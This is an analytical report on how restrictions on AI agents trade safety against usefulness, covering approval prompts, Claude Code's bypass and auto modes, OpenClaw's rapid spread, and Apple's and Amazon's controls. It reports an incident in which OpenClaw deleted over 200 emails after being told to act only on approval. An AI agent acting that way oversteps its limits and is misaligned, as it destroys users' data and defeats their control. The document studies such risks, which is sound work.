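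Researchers could easily mistake the effects of poor planning for the effects of a restriction. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, but required the planning model to write its whole plan without seeing the screen. At first the system completed only 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. They then told the planner to include steps for checking the screen before acting and for handling common obstacles such as cookie pop-ups, and added a tool for checking its assumptions. The system then completed 35 of the 60 under the same restriction. Much of the usefulness apparently lost to the restriction had therefore been lost to poor planning.

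Protection still made the agent much less useful. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected version succeeded 28% of the time on its first attempt and 57% within five attempts. It also processed 1.88 times as much text. An agent can retry a font change, but it can't make five attempts at sending an email to a customer.

Weak ability can also hide how much a restriction reduces usefulness. Without any defence, the open model Llama 3.3 70B completed only 10% of the AgentDyn tasks. With DRIFT it completed 11.7%, so the safeguard seemed to do no harm, although it cut GPT-4o's rate from 53.3% to 30%. Llama completed so few tasks without DRIFT that there was little for the safeguard to reduce. A restriction that has no effect on usefulness today may therefore have a large one as agents improve, and developers would need to test it again with each new model.

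### The case against too much restriction

Unlike a few seconds lost to a needless prompt, an agent deleting a database can make the news. If a restriction wastes two minutes a day for each of a million people, and they value their time at $30 an hour, the total loss is $1 million a day, but no single user loses enough to complain much. By this argument, a developer that gets blamed for accidents and gets little credit for saving time will tend to restrict its agents too much. The $1 million doesn't include the value of work that people never hand over because the agent can't do it.

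Anthropic's February study suggests that broad approval rules are badly targeted. Only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from other companies' agents appeared irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before those actions would interrupt its user eight times in 1,000 actions, far less often than one that needs approval for every step. However, Claude classified the actions, and some reversible mistakes still take days to repair.

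The harm that restrictions prevent is also hard to see. Nobody reports the database that an agent would have deleted without a sandbox. The time users would save without a restriction and the accidents it prevents both have to be estimated, and no major developer appears to have published both estimates for the same restriction.

Developers also have incentives to limit restrictions. A company that charges by usage loses revenue when a restriction stops an agent from working, and customers can easily cancel a product that annoys them. A restriction is excessive only if the use it prevents is worth more than the harm it avoids, so developers could be too strict about some tasks and too lax about others.

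### How limits can make agents more useful

A restriction can also let a company allow work it would otherwise forbid. Vorwerck describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, disliked answering approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let agents run without any checks. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, started building a substitute that would approve the routine 90% of actions and send the rest to a person, but he dropped it when auto mode came out. He has since left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests waiting.

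Auto mode might have blocked a few actions that an agent without limits would have taken for Zhou. But Nuro wouldn't have allowed such an agent, so the realistic alternative was one that stopped at its first approval prompt and waited until morning. Anthropic chose Nuro as a success story, and three pull requests may not be worth much, but the example shows that how much usefulness a restriction appears to sacrifice depends on what the restricted agent is compared with.

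Safeguards can also save users time on repairs. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, each of which saves half an hour, but one goes badly wrong and takes 20 hours to fix. The user comes out 30 hours ahead. If a safeguard needlessly blocks four tasks but catches 80% of the serious failures, the user saves 48 hours and loses four to repairs on average, for a net gain of 44 hours.

The result depends on how often the agent fails. If it fails once in 1,000 tasks, the same safeguard prevents 1.6 hours of repairs per 100 tasks on average but loses two hours of useful work, so the user is slightly better off without it. With these numbers, the safeguard breaks even at one serious failure in 800 tasks. A developer that knows the safeguard's false positive rate but not the agent's failure rate can't tell whether the safeguard saves customers time.

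*AgentGuard* (2026) tested a coding agent with 15 safeguards based on earlier failures, running it 300 times on 100 tasks. Reviewers found that the safeguards made the agent safer in 129 runs, and in 100 of those it still did all the harmless work. It left some harmless work undone in 55 of the 300 runs, often because it gave up after a safeguard intervened, even though it could have continued safely. The average cost rose by 2.5%, from 15.8 to 16.2 cents a run.

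The customers in Vorwerck's article also keep some limits that slow them down. Zhou reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before it sends them. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each action by hand when the agent works on live systems, where he weighs the time saved against "how catastrophic" a mistake could be.

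## Do restrictions push users to less careful tools?

Many people loosen the limits on the agent they already use, and repeated approval prompts seem to be a main reason. There is much weaker evidence that strict limits drive people to a different, less careful product. OpenClaw, an agent with few built-in limits, spread very quickly in early 2026, but it was also free, new and easy to reach from a phone.

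Users usually lose more protection by switching to another tool than by loosening the restrictions on the one they have. A programmer who turns off Claude Code's permission prompts still has a model that Anthropic trained to resist prompt injection, and her deny rules still apply. If she moves to another agent, she may lose both, and Anthropic can no longer offer her a safer setting.

### Loosening the limits from inside

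In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule that allowed shell commands in advance, according to Anthropic. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Some of these rules allow far more than they seem to. For example, a user might write `Bash(python:*)` to stop questions about running tests, but it lets the agent run any Python program without asking, including one that deletes files or sends data over the internet. Anthropic says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules like the Python one, which it considers essentially equivalent. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule had more or less switched off the prompts for commands in the first case, and about half had in the second.

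Bypass mode goes further, and 25% of interactive sessions started in it. Anthropic adds that 62% of users had either used bypass mode at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, so the 62% includes people who only turned off the prompt for one harmless command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so it could come from a small group of heavy users. For example, if one user in ten ran 30 sessions a week, all in bypass mode, and everyone else ran ten without it, a quarter of all sessions would start in bypass mode.

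Using bypass mode isn't always careless. Someone who runs an agent on a disposable virtual machine with no passwords on it risks little. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the bypass sessions ran in such an environment.

Still, some people do say they bypass permission checks because of the prompts. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed, and who sometimes goes straight to bypass mode, said an agent is hardly faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic says permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards skipping the checks entirely. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer who still checks work on live systems by hand, told Vorwerck that he had wanted the speed of bypass mode without its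 exposure to a bad prompt. Auto mode appeals to such users because it removes most permission prompts but still has a safety check.

Some interviewees gave agents blanket permission but kept certain tools, credentials or sensitive code off-limits. In the survey, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission.

People may not want looser rules until an assistant has interrupted them with many questions. Yan had one group write rules for an assistant before supervising it, when it had not yet interrupted them at all. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The participants had no software background and were thinking about things like email and bank records, so programmers might have chosen differently.

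A broad allow rule that a user writes out of irritation can stay in effect after the irritation has passed. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, but they take effect again when the user leaves it. A programmer who returns to manual approval for a delicate job may get fewer prompts than she expects because of a rule she wrote months earlier.

### The compliance budget

Security researchers noticed this pattern long before AI agents existed. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) found that employees who had to manage many changing passwords wrote them down or chose predictable ones, and blamed much of this on rules that didn't fit how people worked. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) drew on interviews with employees of two large companies to argue that people will put only so much effort into their employer's security, and start looking for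 ways around the rules when more is demanded.

Suppose a programmer is willing to spend five minutes a day on approval prompts, which is enough time to answer 30 at ten seconds each. If her agent produces 60, she could answer half and find some way to ignore the rest, but it is much easier to turn on bypass mode, which removes all 60. The 30 extra prompts have then led her to give up the 30 she was willing to answer. She immediately loses a safeguard that approval fatigue would have weakened gradually.

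Users tolerate some restrictions much more readily than others. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people using OpenClaw. One user was content with a standing rule that the agent could send nothing without a human. Another complained that the agent kept asking permission to do things it had just been told to do. A third had to keep a browser window open to approve each step because the requests never appeared where they should have.

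An AI model labelled each post with the value at stake, such as privacy or control, and whether the user's experience supported it. Among posts about approvals and other points where the user steps in, 67.7% described a good experience, compared with 54.6% of all posts. OpenClaw users set up many of these checkpoints themselves, which might explain the higher share.

### What OpenClaw allowed

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first released OpenClaw in November 2025. People install it on their own computer or a rented server and give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, they also choose the AI model behind it, which can be a commercial model or one that runs on their own machine.

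OpenClaw can run shell commands and access a user's files, email, calendar and other accounts. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), it can also extend itself by installing add-ons called skills or changing its own code. People have used such agents to trade stocks, which OpenAI's Operator refused to do at all. One Reddit user was planning to give an agent its own phone number and a debit card.

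Claude Code's bypass mode already let an agent run commands without asking, so mainstream products weren't stricter than OpenClaw in every respect. According to Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, OpenClaw's contribution was to open up a coding agent's abilities to a much broader range of uses. For most of OpenClaw's first year, people who wanted this kind of always-on assistant couldn't get one from Meta or OpenAI, whose Muse and dots arrived only in September 2026. Meta had been developing its agent for a long time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), but caution may not have caused the delay.

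### How it spread and what went wrong

OpenClaw passed 100,000 stars on GitHub in January 2026 and 250,000 by March, according to NVIDIA's *What OpenClaw Agents Mean for Every Organization*, which also reports more than two million visitors in a single week. NVIDIA sells technology for running agents, but other sources report a similar scale. The star count was above 360,000 in May and 370,000 in August.

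OpenClaw gained roughly 110,000 stars between March and May but only about 10,000 in the following three months. A star works like a bookmark, so it shows interest but not use. Someone who installs OpenClaw and soon deletes it will probably never remove the star.

In the best-known accident, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. On her real one, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

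Yue suspected that the size of the real inbox caused the problem. When an agent's working memory fills up, it compresses earlier material to continue, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent apparently lost her instruction to wait during this compression. Her weeks of testing didn't reveal the problem because a small inbox would never have filled the memory. A permission that let the agent read email but not delete it would have worked however full the memory was.

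*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) attributes the weakness to the design, which combines untrusted material, independent action, add-ons and privileged access in a single loop. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that people could give OpenClaw more authority than they realised. Much of the risk comes from skills, because the agent decides when to use them.

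Some users reduced the danger themselves. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files, and others bought a separate computer for it. These purchases contributed to a shortage of Mac Minis, according to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*.

Employers and governments mostly responded with bans or warnings. Thoughtworks restricted OpenClaw on the systems it manages, but doubted it could keep the restriction indefinitely if such agents were as productive as supporters claimed. In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises warned staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices. A month earlier, thousands of people had attended an OpenClaw training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, published a paper on the agent's risks.

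OpenAI, by contrast, hired Steinberger in February and now supports the project. It also runs persistent agents internally, which it says it secures with sandboxing, auto-review and monitoring.

OpenClaw has meanwhile added restrictions of its own, and these have drawn complaints too. OpenClaw says its team closed more than 700 moderation issues in one month on ClawHub, its marketplace for skills. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills an automated check had wrongly flagged. The project's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, still says there is no perfectly secure way to set up OpenClaw, and that he wouldn't give such an agent unlimited access to his own business.

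### Did restrictions cause the switch?

OpenClaw's popularity shows that many people wanted an agent with wide access, but not how many of them left a stricter product to get one, or whether they would have stayed if that product had allowed more.

The Reddit posts partly support the idea that people were looking for freedom. Autonomy was the most common value in them, at 19.9%, and users often described expanding the agent's access. But dependability was almost as common, at 19.8%, and the two main values concerned with cost together made up 22.9%. Under 3% of posts were mainly about approvals and similar oversight. "Autonomy" is also a broad label here. Many of these users were pleased that the agent had saved them work, which an agent that asks before spending money could also do.

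Price, rather than restrictions, could plausibly explain why people use OpenClaw, though it isn't always cheap. The software is free, but most people pay for the model behind it. One user found that the agent was running up charges by checking 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled. Users compared prices closely, and one reported getting more use out of a $40 GitHub Copilot plan than out of Claude accounts costing $100. When people were disappointed with OpenClaw, they often changed the model or the company hosting it and kept using OpenClaw.

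*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* attributes OpenClaw's rapid adoption to convenience and easy setup. Convenience seems right, since people could reach the agent through an app they already used. It is more doubtful that setup was easy. One Reddit user who had finished installing OpenClaw called the process "still annoying as hell". Ma and colleagues compared six groups of posts, and the least positive group was about whether ordinary people could use the agent at all.

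Openness and novelty probably mattered too. A user who runs both the agent and the model at home doesn't have to send private files to an AI company, and some people will choose that no matter what mainstream products allow. If curiosity accounted for much of the early rush, we would expect a slowdown like the one after May.

These posts can't settle the question, because they come only from people who tried OpenClaw. They leave out everyone who found ChatGPT or Claude restrictive and stayed anyway. Some OpenClaw users must also have kept their old product, so they took on a new risk without leaving the tool they already used. A developer could get better evidence by tightening a limit for randomly chosen customers and comparing their cancellation rate with that of other customers. A survey could ask new OpenClaw users what they had used before and what it wouldn't let them do.

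Muse's popularity is a small piece of evidence against the argument that restrictions push users to less careful tools. The app requires approval for every purchase, yet it was the top free app in Apple's US App Store a week after its launch, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. The approval prompts evidently didn't put off millions of people who wanted an agent that was easy to install.

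### When a stricter limit backfires

A stricter limit reduces harm among the people who stay and may increase it among those who leave. Let L be the average harm per user under loose rules, S the harm under strict rules and U the harm from the alternative tool. If a share p of users switch, the average harm under strict rules is:

(1 − p) × S + p × U

This is lower than L only if:

p < (L − S) / (U − S)

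Suppose L is 4, S is 1 and U is 10, in any unit of harm. The threshold is then 3/9, or one third. With 1,000 users, the loose rules cause 4,000 units of harm. If 200 people switch, the strict rules cause 800 units among those who stay and 2,000 among those who leave, for a total of 2,800. If 400 switch, the total is 4,600, which is more harm than the loose rules cause.

| Situation | L | S | U | Strict rules backfire if more than this share switch |
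|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 4 | 1 | 10 | 33% |
| **Far more dangerous alternative** | 4 | 1 | 40 | 8% |
| **Safer alternative** | 4 | 1 | 6 | 60% |
| **Restriction that prevents little harm** | 4 | 3.5 | 10 | 8% |

The last row is the most worrying for approval prompts. A prompt would cut harm from 4 to about 3.5 if users caught as few dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did. A restriction that weak can drive away only a few users before total harm rises, while a sandbox that prevented most of the harm could lose a third of them without raising it. If the alternative is no more dangerous than the loose version of the original product, strict rules can't increase total harm by driving users to it.

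The formula also helps check claims about switching. Someone who says a limit is counterproductive needs to estimate how many people will leave and how much worse off they will be. OpenClaw's popularity is not enough to estimate either.

### What the calculation leaves out

Harm per user should include harm to other people in all three numbers, because an agent with access to someone's messages also has access to what others wrote to her. Those people didn't choose the agent and can't switch away from it. Including them probably raises U the most, since a careless tool with full access to a computer exposes everyone its owner writes to.

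The calculation also leaves out people who respond to a strict limit by giving up on agents. If 10% of users stop, agents can no longer harm them, and the threshold in the original example rises from 33% to 34%. This makes the strict rules look better only because the calculation doesn't include the benefit these users lose. A freelancer who goes back to sorting her invoices by hand is safe from the agent, but she also loses an evening a week. A full comparison would weigh the harm under each set of rules against the value people get from their agents.

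People who switch also differ from the tool's typical users. They may be the heaviest users, who give an agent the most access and so have the most to lose. Or they may be skilled enough to run OpenClaw on a separate machine, where it can do less damage than on an office worker's laptop. U should be the harm to the people who switch, which could be well above or well below the average for the tool.

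The right threshold for restricting a feature depends on the kind of harm. When a developer withholds a capability that no other tool offers, people who might misuse it can't get it elsewhere. The argument that restrictions push users to less careful tools is stronger against limits on everyday tasks, such as moving files or answering email, because many tools can do them.

### Competition between developers

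A developer's own records can make a stricter limit look more successful than it is. In the example where 400 of 1,000 users leave, the developer's incident reports would show harm falling from 4,000 units to 600, but would leave out the 4,000 units that occur on other companies' products.

A developer may lose money on a limit that reduces total harm. Suppose each user pays $20 a month and only 200 leave. Total harm falls by 30%, but the developer loses $4,000 a month. It then has a reason to loosen the limit, even though the limit does more good than harm, and to justify this by citing the danger that users will switch to less careful tools.

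The pressure is stronger when companies compete for the same customers. *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI* (Olson, 2026) described Anthropic and Google as racing to build agents that can act independently, just after OpenAI hired Steinberger. Meta and OpenAI then launched their always-on agents within three weeks of each other. If one of them had required users to stay and watch, as OpenAI did on sensitive sites in 2025, its customers could have moved to the other. If both had required it, fewer people would have had an easy alternative, though OpenClaw would still have been available.

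Competition can also reward a careful product. Nuro already used Claude Code but wouldn't let its engineers skip permission checks. Once it had auto mode, it began leaving agents to work overnight. Anthropic also advertises how auto mode's test results compare with OpenAI's. Safety is easiest to sell to employers with security teams. People choosing a personal agent from an app store can see right away how often it interrupts them, but they can't easily see how well it resists prompt injection.

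### When other companies set the limits

A developer's restrictions matter less if the computer, shop or bank the agent depends on has its own. These can apply to careful and careless agents alike, so a user can't avoid them by switching agents.

In autumn 2026, Apple began tightening Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that gives an app access to nearly everything on the computer. This came after the columnist Jason Aten found Muse copying messages he thought he had kept private. Apple said some developers were using the setting without users' full understanding, and that this could also compromise the privacy of the people those users write to. Engadget notes that OpenClaw, dots and Muse often encourage people to turn it on.

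The following month Apple added a warning to a test version of macOS. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that users must review and accept a list of what the app will be able to do, including reading, changing, deleting and exporting all their data. Apple also tells users on that screen that the Mac won't be able to protect that data from the app.

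Users can still agree, so the warning shares some of the weaknesses of an approval prompt. It should cause less fatigue, though, because a person sees it only once for each app. It also covers the decision that most affects how much damage the agent could do. If controls like this cut U from 10 to 6 and left the other values unchanged, the switching threshold would rise from 33% to 60%. These controls would not protect someone who runs OpenClaw on a rented server.

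Amazon went further and blocked Meta's Muse agent from shopping on its site on September 20, 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse away. It objected that Meta hadn't sought permission, that Muse seemed to store customers' credentials and that it could look through their order histories. According to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*, Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, which Muse didn't do. Meta responded that Muse can't see passwords and asks before taking sensitive actions.

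The demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, since a shop can't properly investigate a strange order if it doesn't know that software placed it. But Amazon also has a commercial interest in the block. It sells through its own AI shopping tools and bars every outside agent from its store, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*, so even a developer that spends money on purchase approvals is shut out.

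Amazon's legal power to keep agents out is also uncertain. It had earlier tried to stop Comet, the AI company Perplexity's browser. When a customer asks Comet's assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to Wilson Sonsini's (2026) account of the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling. Digital Trends reports that a recent ruling weakened Amazon's position under federal anti-hacking law, but that Amazon may still be able to rely on its terms of service.

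For now the block inconveniences shoppers little. TechCentral.ie notes that people seldom buy through agents and mostly use them for research. Someone who wants a coffee maker can still ask Muse to compare models, then order one on Amazon herself. The block would be a bigger problem for a person who can't easily use a shopping site, or for a small business that reorders dozens of items a week.
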